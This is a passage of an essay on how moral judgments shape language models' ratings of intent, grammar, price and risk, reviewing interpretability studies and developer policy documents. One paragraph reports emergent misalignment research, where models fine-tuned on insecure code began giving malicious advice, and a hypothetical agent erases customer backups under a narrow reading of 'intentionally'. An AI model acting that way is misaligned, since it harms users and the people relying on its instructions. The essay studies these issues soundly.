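Models also don't copy every human habit of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared people and models on causal problems that didn't involve moral norms. People tend to expect independent causes to occur together, but most models treated them as independent. Most models also showed strong *explaining away*. If either rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet, learning that it rained makes the sprinkler a less likely explanation, and people adjust for this much less than they should.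 A general tendency to imitate human reasoning, including its errors, therefore doesn't adequately explain why models answer like people about the chairman.

Models' answers to questions about fault are some evidence against the idea that they blame first and find grounds later. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and models judged patients whose own behavior had harmed their health. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether a patient was responsible for the behavior itself, but on further questions about responsibility, models that did not reason at length before answering held patients notably less responsible than people did. The paper interprets this to mean that models were willing to say what the patient had caused but were reluctant to assign fault. Training that discourages harsh remarks about patients could produce this reluctance. If so, the reluctance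 might not extend to the chairman, whom early models blamed heavily.

### Probabilities after a bad outcome

Almeida and colleagues also used an experiment by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń to test whether a bad outcome changes a model's estimate of how probable that outcome was. The model estimated the probability that something bad would happen, was told whether it had happened, and then estimated the probability again. It also rated how negligent the person was and how much blame and punishment they deserved.

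All four models gave higher probabilities after a bad outcome than after a neutral one. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six ratings changed by at least 1.43 on Cohen's scale, whereas the largest change among people was 0.83. Part of this difference arises because the scale divides the change by the spread of answers, and the models' answers varied less than people's. Some increase in the probability can also be reasonable, as with the collapsed balcony.

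That justification doesn't apply in a second version of the experiment, which describes both outcomes before asking any questions. In all 99 usable runs, GPT-4 then put the probability at 50 percent for both outcomes, while still assigning more blame when the outcome was bad. A person who passes the reflection test and keeps probability separate from blame would answer the same way. Claude 2.1 also gave similar probabilities for the two outcomes, but still rated the person as much more negligent after the bad one. For Llama 2, seeing both outcomes increased the differences on every question but one. Comparing outcomes can therefore correct one model's judgment and make another's worse, so researchers can't assume that methods for reducing bias in people will work on models.

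### What fine-tuning adds

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions to investigate where the side-effect effect comes from. It uses 80 short stories, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a beneficial one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused their deaths. Each model rates each story 283 times, at slightly varying temperatures.

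The table shows the average ratings. The number in a model's name is its size, so a 9B model has 9 billion adjustable numbers. The gap is the average for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

| Model | Gap in the base model | Harm, fine-tuned | Benefit, fine-tuned | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
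| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

All six base models had small gaps, and all six fine-tuned models had much larger ones. Raimondi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories, giving harmful side effects an average of 7.62 and beneficial ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. They consider the comparison consistent with the view that language models often amplify human biases. But only the two larger Gemma models had a clearly wider gap than people did, and the gaps in the Llama and Mistral models were about half as wide as the human one. Twenty-two people are also too few for a precise comparison.

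The base models showed surprisingly little of the effect, given that the text they learned from presumably contains many examples of people talking this way. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that predicting text captures such patterns without requiring a model to make consistent judgments, and that fine-tuning then strengthens an existing weak asymmetry. They did not test which part of fine-tuning does this. It could be the training on examples of good answers or the later training on people's preferences.

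A simpler explanation is that the base models often followed the word "Answer" with a plausible number that had little to do with the story. Their averages were all between 3.5 and 5.6, as we would expect if this were so. Researchers could check by including stories with obvious answers. If a base model rated a deliberate killing as no more intentional than an accident, we could conclude very little from the absence of a side-effect effect in that model.

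### Replacing a layer's activations

Each layer of a language model changes the activations and passes them to the next. Raimondi and colleagues used a technique called *layer patching* to find out which layers the gap depends on:

1. Give the same story to the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. At one layer, replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the calculation, and record the rating.
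4. Do this for all the stories, then repeat the process for every other layer.

Patching at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral 7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates the effect in a few middle and later layers, and that a targeted change can remove it without retraining.

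This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The activations at any layer depend on all the earlier layers, so replacing them with the base model's activations produces what is in effect the base model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model after it. Patching near the end would therefore almost recreate the base model, which had hardly any gap.

Patching nearer the middle is more informative. For some further tests, the researchers patched Llama at layer 11 of 32, Mistral at layer 15 of 32 and Gemma at layer 19 of 42, where the remaining gap was also small. So the fine-tuned layers after those points produce little gap when they receive the base model's activations. The full gap depends on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, possibly across many of them.

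The further tests measured whether patching damaged the models' other abilities. Raimondi and colleagues report only minor losses, of around 1 percent. That is true of the averages, but the individual scores for Mistral, as proportions of correct answers, tell a different story:

| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
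| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Patching lowered Mistral's score on TruthfulQA from 0.559 to 0.461 and Gemma's by almost 0.05. Gains on two other tests hid Mistral's loss in the average. On all four tests, the patched Mistral model was closer to the base model than to the fine-tuned one, or about equally close to both. Patching seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the side-effect effect. None of the four tests measures whether a model still follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests, which are two of the main aims of fine-tuning.

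Raimondi and colleagues call the effect a moral bias and describe the patched models as free of it. But if most people who call the chairman's harm intentional are using the word correctly, a model that does the same has learned what the word means. By that standard, patching made the models worse, because a gap of zero is further from the human gap of 3.15 than Llama's original 1.60 was. Gemma 2 27B's gap of 6.07, almost twice the human one, is more plausibly a fault. Even that could reflect a more consistent use of the same concept, because an average over many people mixes different readings of "intentionally", while a single model may apply one reading every time.

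### Moral value in grammar and price ratings

That defense is harder to make when moral content affects a grammar rating. Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients. They made four versions of each, with between zero and more than four grammatical errors, so that moral quality and grammar varied independently. Separate groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and for grammar, from −10 to 10. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05. People rated the grammar of the error-free kidney sentence 8.88 and that of the error-free fake medicine sentence 8.21.

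In Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding correlation was 0.46. The grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop received an average grammar rating of −3.77, while "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages" averaged 9.29, even though "saving" should be "savings". Cho and colleagues call this mixing *value entanglement*. The entanglement went in only one direction, since the model's morality ratings hardly depended on grammar and closely matched people's.

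Terrible deeds and bad grammar are both uncommon in text, so the model might have given low ratings to anything unusual. Cho and colleagues tested this using *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. The correlation was still 0.40 in a set of sentences chosen so that the versions with more errors were no more improbable than the others.

For a second set, the researchers added an object of known price to each of the 17 actions. In one sentence, the speaker notices a watch on a nurse's wrist while donating a kidney, and the watch is either a cheap Casio or one of three more expensive watches. The language model had to rate the value of the "purchasable good" from near $0 to over $1,000,000. The table shows how closely the ratings of several language models correlated with morality and with what they were supposed to measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

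| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Grammar rating with people's grammar ratings | Price rating with morality | Price rating with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
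| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The large commercial models of 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no reliable influence of morality on either rating. Size alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-OSS 20B did nearly as well and Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than three times as large, did not. Across all the models, the number of parameters was almost unrelated to how strongly morality influenced the grammar ratings. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other, which suggests that how developers train them matters more than size.

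The price results are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices and did not ask people to rate the objects, so we don't know whether people's ratings would also have depended on morality. The instructions were also ambiguous. The model had to rate "the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good involved", and some sentences contain more than one purchasable good. In one, the speaker crashes into an ex-partner's car parked next to a Ferrari, and a reader could reasonably rate the damaged car instead of the Ferrari. Another reader might rate the economic value of the whole event, which would be high for a clean water project and low for an attack on a crowd. Those ratings would correlate with morality even if the reader did not confuse moral and economic value.

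Ambiguity probably explains only part of the result, since several models understood the question as the researchers intended. The grammar result doesn't have this problem, because people and models received almost the same instructions, which told them to consider the number of errors.

### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether moral information was causing the bad ratings, Cho and colleagues changed it inside three models. In *directional ablation*, a researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction, here the one that tracks moral value, and leaves the rest alone. If x is the activations and d is the direction, as a vector of length 1, the new activations are

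x′ = x − α(d · x)d.

Setting α to 1 removes the moral component. Cho and colleagues found that this did not reliably affect even the models' moral ratings, so they set α to 2, which reverses the component's sign but keeps its size. Activations that had indicated a good deed would then indicate an equally bad one.

Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B reduced the correlation between its moral judgments and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. But its grammar and price ratings became more accurate. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were similar. Ratings of animal size, which have nothing to do with value, did not change consistently.

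This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the moral information and the other ratings improved. It is not entirely clear why they improved. If reversing the component had only reversed its influence, good deeds should have received low marks for grammar, which would be just as inaccurate. The researchers changed one layer at a time, so later layers may have partly restored the original information, and the two influences may have cancelled out. The improvement also varied between layers, and 0.55 is the highest of many results. The method is better suited to finding the cause of the problem than to fixing it, since a model with worse moral judgment would create other problems.

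### Two origins, and a possible link to misalignment

Cho and colleagues also compared base models with fine-tuned ones and found entanglement in both. They suspect that because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains, a model learning to predict text represents these kinds of value in similar ways. The side-effect effect, by contrast, was nearly absent from the base models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, which suggests that it mostly appears during fine-tuning.

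The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because Raimondi and colleagues compared base models' ratings, while Cho and colleagues compared their activations. A base model may produce ratings almost arbitrarily, and its activations can contain moral information that doesn't affect its answers, so fine-tuning might teach it to use information it already had. Gemma 2 9B was in both studies, so researchers could test this by reversing its moral direction while it rates side effects. If the gap between its ratings of harmful and helpful side effects disappeared, the two effects would share at least one cause.

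Entanglement may also be related to *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly in other ways too, such as giving malicious advice. Later studies found that a single direction in a model's activations may cause many of these behaviors. Cho and colleagues suggest that the bad behavior spreads because the model represents different kinds of badness in similar ways before fine-tuning, so training it to write bad code also pushes it toward other bad conduct.

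Cho and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work. It predicts that emergent misalignment should be stronger in models that entangle kinds of value more, such as Qwen2.5 7B, than in models such as GPT-OSS 20B. In its simplest form, it also predicts that fine-tuning a model to write ungrammatical sentences would make its behavior worse. But moral content affected the models' grammar ratings much more than grammar affected their moral ratings, so training on bad grammar may not have this effect. Training on flawed code might also spread bad behavior because knowingly giving someone unsafe code is itself a way of harming them.

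## Which influences an AI system should reproduce

Developers who can strengthen or weaken moral influences on a model's answers have to decide which to keep. They could try to make the model use words as ordinary people do, or as people would after reflecting and correcting their mistakes. They could also have it report the facts and the evaluation separately, or let its answer depend on the task. Under all four policies, the model would rate a grammatical sentence highly for grammar even if its content were cruel, but it would often apply words such as "intentionally", "cause" and "cruel" differently depending on the policy.

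### Meaning the same thing by a word

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. An adult and a young child may both want to divide some juice fairly. But if the juice is split equally between a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one, the child thinks the tall glass holds more, so they disagree about whether the division is fair. AI systems' concepts can also differ from people's. One image classifier learned to associate the label "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

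Rane and colleagues set a goal for *concept alignment*, which is that talking to an AI system should work as well as talking to a person. This is a good reason to reproduce a moral influence that is part of a word's meaning. Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to delete customer data intentionally. The agent could free disk space by running a program that it knows will also erase several customers' backups. If the agent takes "intentionally" to mean only "as a goal", the instruction allows this. The person who wrote the instruction would almost certainly say that the agent had deleted the backups intentionally.

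Evaluative concepts also help explain people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. It proposes that AI systems learn what evaluative concepts mean and treat them as inputs to people's decisions. For example, a farmer who rejects a cheap way of keeping hens because it is cruel would probably reject a cruel way of keeping pigs. A system that had only recorded which henhouse the farmer preferred would have little basis for advising the farmer about pigs.

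But a system can give the same answers as people without having the same concept. Rane and colleagues discuss an example by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behavior fits both. Similarly, a model that called every foreseen harm intentional would agree with most people about the chairman but not about the city planner who regretted putting people out of work. To find out which concept a model has learned, developers need to test it on cases where the possible concepts lead to different answers.

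Ordinary judgment also contains mistakes. A system that matched people's estimates of danger would rate a child as less safe because the mother was meeting a lover. Defenders of concept alignment can reply that people have a good concept of danger but sometimes misapply it, so the system should copy the concept and not the mistake. This seems right, but then developers can't just match what people say and need some other way to identify the mistakes. They also need a policy for words like "intentionally", which competent speakers seem to understand in different ways.

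### What people would say on reflection

One way to identify the mistakes is to ask which judgments people would stand by after thinking carefully. The usual method of fine-tuning doesn't do this, because it relies on people's preferences between answers, which don't include their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of preferences in general, pointing out that someone who puts their career before their relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Likewise, two raters may both prefer the answer that says the chairman acted intentionally, one because it fits the ordinary meaning of "intentionally" and the other out of anger at him. Training on their preferences could strengthen both a proper influence and a distortion.

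Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use *thick models of value*, which represent why people hold their values and how those values are connected. A thick model could show, for example, that someone cares about their health because they want to be there for their children. It should also distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. They give the rejection of slavery as an example of a change that a list of preferences can't distinguish from an arbitrary one.

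Edelman and colleagues take the word "thick" partly from the philosophical distinction between thick and thin concepts, but they apply it to models of values. Williams calls a concept thick if it describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" does. Edelman and colleagues call a model thick if it has enough structure to show what the values are and what justifies them. They contrast thick models with preference rankings, which leave out the reasons, and with plain text, which doesn't specify what values are. The rule "don't be cruel" therefore contains a thick concept but is not a thick model. A thick model could also represent what someone means by "good", which is a thin concept.

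A thick model of cruelty might represent an act as cruel because someone caused an evil and was indifferent to it. If the model's users came to believe that fish pain is an evil, its judgment of the angler could change. But if McDowell was right that no description captures which acts are cruel, a model with a fixed structure might miss some of them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

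Different ways of reflecting can lead to different answers, as they did with the chairman stories. Developers would have to choose a method, and their choice could determine the answer. Cusimano and Lombrozo also found that some people approve of moral bias, so reflection may leave some of it in place.

A system also has to predict what people would think on reflection, and the prediction may be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI on a similar problem about users' choices. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help the user think about it, but that prediction doesn't entitle the model to act as if the user had chosen not to send it. The same caution makes sense for the meanings of words. A model that has concluded that "intentionally" should mean "on purpose" can propose this to a user, but if it adopts the new meaning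 without telling anyone, people will misunderstand its answers.

### Reporting facts and evaluations separately

A system could instead tell people what happened and then, separately, how someone might evaluate it. Readers with different moral views could all use the first part, just as Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could both use the same probability. Readers could also check whether a moral reaction had changed the facts in the report.

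An AI system can report the facts of one case without analyzing the concept of cruelty. It can say that the fish was in pain, and that the angler knew and went on eating his sandwich. These facts give readers what they need to judge whether he was cruel, even if no formula covers every cruel act. Philosophers who think that thick concepts are inseparable might object that nobody can divide "cruel" into a description and an evaluation, but reporting these facts doesn't require dividing it.

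A more serious objection is that leaving out a word can mislead people. If someone asks whether a massacre was cruel and is told only the number of dead, they may conclude that the cruelty is in doubt. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant. But they also count misleading implications as deception, and call deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

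Separating the two parts also doesn't make the description neutral. "Police shot 40 protesters" and "protesters set fire to a police station, and 40 people died" could both accurately describe the same evening. A writer who avoids all evaluative words still has to choose which facts to include, and moral views can influence that choice without showing in the wording.

### Letting the task decide

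Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, rather than for aligning AI with the combined preferences of humanity. They think the people with a stake in a system should agree on its standards. On this view, a system that helps a court should use the legal definition of intent, and one that helps a novelist should probably use the ordinary sense of the word.

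People already understand many answers as applying only within a particular practice or set of rules. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card's meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. Similarly, "Under the criminal code, he did not act intentionally" makes no claim about how people use "intentionally" elsewhere.

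The main difficulty is that the person who sets the task may have an interest in the answer. A company investigating an injury would often prefer a narrow definition of "intentional", while the injured worker would prefer a broad one. If both sides had agreed on a definition in advance, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, the company could not choose one to suit itself afterward. But there is no agreed standard for answering most questions people ask a chatbot, and the chatbot often has no information about why they are asking.

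The policy therefore needs a limit. A task can determine which definition a system uses, which facts it puts first and how much detail it gives, but not what happened or how probable something is.

### Five requests

Suppose a warehouse manager learns that running a conveyor belt faster will injure some packers. She says she doesn't care and just wants to clear the backlog. She speeds up the belt, and two packers get hurt. The company asks an AI system to write the incident report and say whether she injured them intentionally. A good answer would be: "She knew that the faster belt would injure packers and ran it to clear the backlog, but there is no sign that she wanted to hurt anyone. Most people would call this intentional, though the company's rules may define the word more narrowly."

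An AI system that matches ordinary judgment would probably answer with a plain yes. Someone who has decided on reflection that "intentionally" should mean "on purpose" would say no. Under separate reporting, the system would give only the first sentence, and under the task-based policy it would look up the company's definition. The first sentence is the most important because all the other answers depend on it. The second is also useful, because a packer who read only that the manager didn't want to hurt anyone might take the report as an excuse for the manager.

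Next, suppose an engineer installs an update on an online store's main server without the required review. The update crashes the server, and the backup doesn't take over because its settings are wrong. If asked what caused the outage, the AI system could answer: "The update crashed the main server and the backup failed to take over. The outage would not have happened without both. The engineer broke the rules by skipping the review."

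People would probably name the engineer, since only the engineer broke a rule. After reflection, they would presumably still consider the missing review relevant, but not the engineer's dress code violation. A task-based answer might start with the backup if the reader wants to prevent the next outage, or with the engineer if the reader is deciding whom to discipline. Naming only the engineer would falsely suggest that the backup didn't matter. Askell and colleagues list selective emphasis as a way to deceive, so an answer can break their rules even if everything in it is true.

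Grading the grammar of a hateful essay is the easiest case. If a teacher wants a grammar mark out of 10 for an essay that praises a racist massacre, the system should say something like "9 out of 10. The only error is a singular verb with a plural subject in the third paragraph." All four policies support this mark, including the one that matches ordinary people, because ordinary people don't let morality affect their judgments of grammar.

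The policies could still differ on whether to mention the hatred. A teacher would probably want to know about it, and separate reporting allows a comment after the mark. If the system instead lowered the mark to express disapproval, the teacher might arrange extra grammar lessons for a student whose grammar is fine.

A fourth user asks how likely they are to catch flu at an illegal outdoor rave. A good answer would be: "You're about as likely to catch it there as at a licensed outdoor concert of the same length and crowding. There may be no medical staff, though, so an injury could be more dangerous." The rave's illegality is evidence about the medical staff but not about the spread of flu. If the system reproduced ordinary judgments exactly, it might overstate the risk of flu because many people disapprove of illegal raves. Most people would correct this on reflection, but perhaps not those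 who think a false belief is justified if it keeps someone away from a rave.

If the user lives with a frail grandparent, the system can advise them to stay away at a level of risk that other people would accept, without changing its estimate of the risk.

Finally, someone asks whether Stalin's regime was cruel. The system should answer, "Yes. It was responsible for millions of deaths through forced collectivization, political purges and prison camps, and it ordered many of the killings." Ordinary and reflective judgment agree on this. Under strict separate reporting, the system would leave out the "yes", which would wrongly suggest that the answer is in doubt. Under a task-based policy, it might also leave out the "yes" if a student had asked for a neutral timeline.

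The same question would be harder to answer about a government that flogs thieves under a religious law most of its citizens support. People who agree about how much the flogging hurts may disagree about whether it is cruel, because some of them think the thieves deserve it. Here a system would do better to describe the punishment and explain why critics call it cruel and supporters don't. The law's popular support shows that a one-word answer would take a side in a live moral dispute, though it doesn't show that the punishment isn't cruel.

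### What developers and the US government require

In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even where official bodies disagree. A model that followed this would not exaggerate the risk of the rave, and it would not have to repeat the Texas Medical Association's view that beaches were riskier than waiting rooms.

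The constitution lets compassion influence which facts Claude emphasizes. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. This selective influence is proper as long as it doesn't leave the person with a false belief about what would have saved the animal.

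The guidance on moral language is less definite. On political and social topics, Askell and colleagues want Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible. They also say that the ethical terms they leave undefined have their normal meaning in context, but this explains their own wording and doesn't tell Claude how to describe a regime. It also doesn't settle what to do when a word has more than one normal meaning, as "intentionally" seems to, or when calling a government cruel is both accurate and politically loaded.

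OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. The new version is organized around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that these include honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. Care fits the task-based policy well, since an accident investigator and a historian have different professional norms about words like "cause".

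An older version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025) contained several examples that bear on the five requests. In one, about fairness, a model that gives 5 out of 5 to a proof by a student called Mike should give the same score to an identical proof by a student called Maria. The principle was to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, which also explains why hatred should not affect a grammar mark.

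That version also had different rules for factual and moral questions. The model was supposed to answer factual questions from the best evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally supposed to provide context without taking a side, but it was supposed to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The question about Stalin's regime doesn't fit either category, because "cruel" both describes and evaluates. The model was also supposed to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics except when quoting or citing someone, which might have excluded the word altogether.

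In another of its examples, a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer offers aspects of his leadership that could seem effective, but explains that they were not necessarily "good" in a moral sense, given the millions of deaths. This separate reporting works because "good leader" has one sense about effectiveness and another about morality. It would not work for "cruel", which has no second, non-moral sense.

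Mowshowitz compared the 2026 version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have several independent reasons for the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The flogging case is difficult because honesty, neutrality and respect for the user's own judgment seem to support different answers.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means, among other things, that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless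 the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking supports accurate answers about the rave and the outage. Neutrality is harder to apply, because the order doesn't say how to distinguish an ideological judgment from the correct use of a word such as "cruel". The order also relies on the word "intentionally". A developer that uses a cheap set of training data, knowing it will give its model a political slant and not caring, is in the same position as the chairman. Most people who thought the slant was bad would probably say the developer slanted the model intentionally, but people who thought it was good might disagree.

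### If everyone uses the same system

Thick concepts differ between cultures. Many people do not use the concept "chaste", and communities that share a word may still disagree about what it applies to, as with the floggings. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same system what counts as cruel, modest or disrespectful, its usage could gradually replace theirs. This is an objection to any policy that gives everyone the same verdict, whether that verdict comes from ordinary judgment or from a prediction of what people would think on reflection.

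Developers are aware of the general danger. Askell and colleagues note that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and they want it to avoid making everyone's views the same. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own. If it trained them to obey instructions only when they fit its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company can have a similar effect unintentionally, through vocabulary. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

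One reply is that a system can adapt to the people it is talking to. OpenAI's 2025 document contained an example about the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explained why communities value these councils and mentioned that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer said modern courts should probably replace them. Having many systems with different standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, would also make one company's usage less likely to become everyone's.

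But adapting to each community can reinforce bad concepts. In England before 1991, a system that followed local usage might have told a woman that her husband could not have raped her. Separate reporting is safer here, because the system could have told her that her husband had forced her to have sex, that the law did not call this rape, and that many people thought the law was wrong. She would then have known how others used the word without having to accept their usage.

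Separate reporting reduces the danger of standardization but doesn't remove it, because a system can also standardize which facts people consider relevant. Researchers could measure the effect by having people use one system for several months and testing whether they come to agree more about unfamiliar cases of cruelty or rudeness.

### Judging responsibility without moral influence

Removing moral influence from a model's use of "intentionally" might make the model worse at judging responsibility. If Kelley is right that the concept serves to direct evaluative concern toward some of the things people do, a model that called the harm the warehouse manager caused unintentional would direct concern away from an act she should answer for. The model could describe her aims accurately and still leave a disciplinary panel thinking the injuries were an accident.

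Defenders of separate reporting can reply that the panel doesn't need the word "intentional." It can judge the manager's responsibility from what she knew, what she was trying to do and whether clearing the backlog was a good enough reason to let people get hurt. The last question is a moral one, so moral judgment still affects the outcome, but the panel can see where. Leaving the word out also keeps the panel from counting the same wrongness twice, once in calling the act intentional and again in setting the punishment.

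This reply works for reports written for people, but not for a system that must act on its own understanding of a word. The agent with the customers' backups needs the ordinary concept to follow its instructions. Developers may also be unable to remove the influence from one word without affecting others, since patching Mistral to eliminate the side-effect effect lowered its score on a test of truthfulness. It therefore seems better to train a system to understand "intentionally" in the ordinary way, and to have it state the person's knowledge, aims and reasons whenever someone's job or liberty might depend on the answer.
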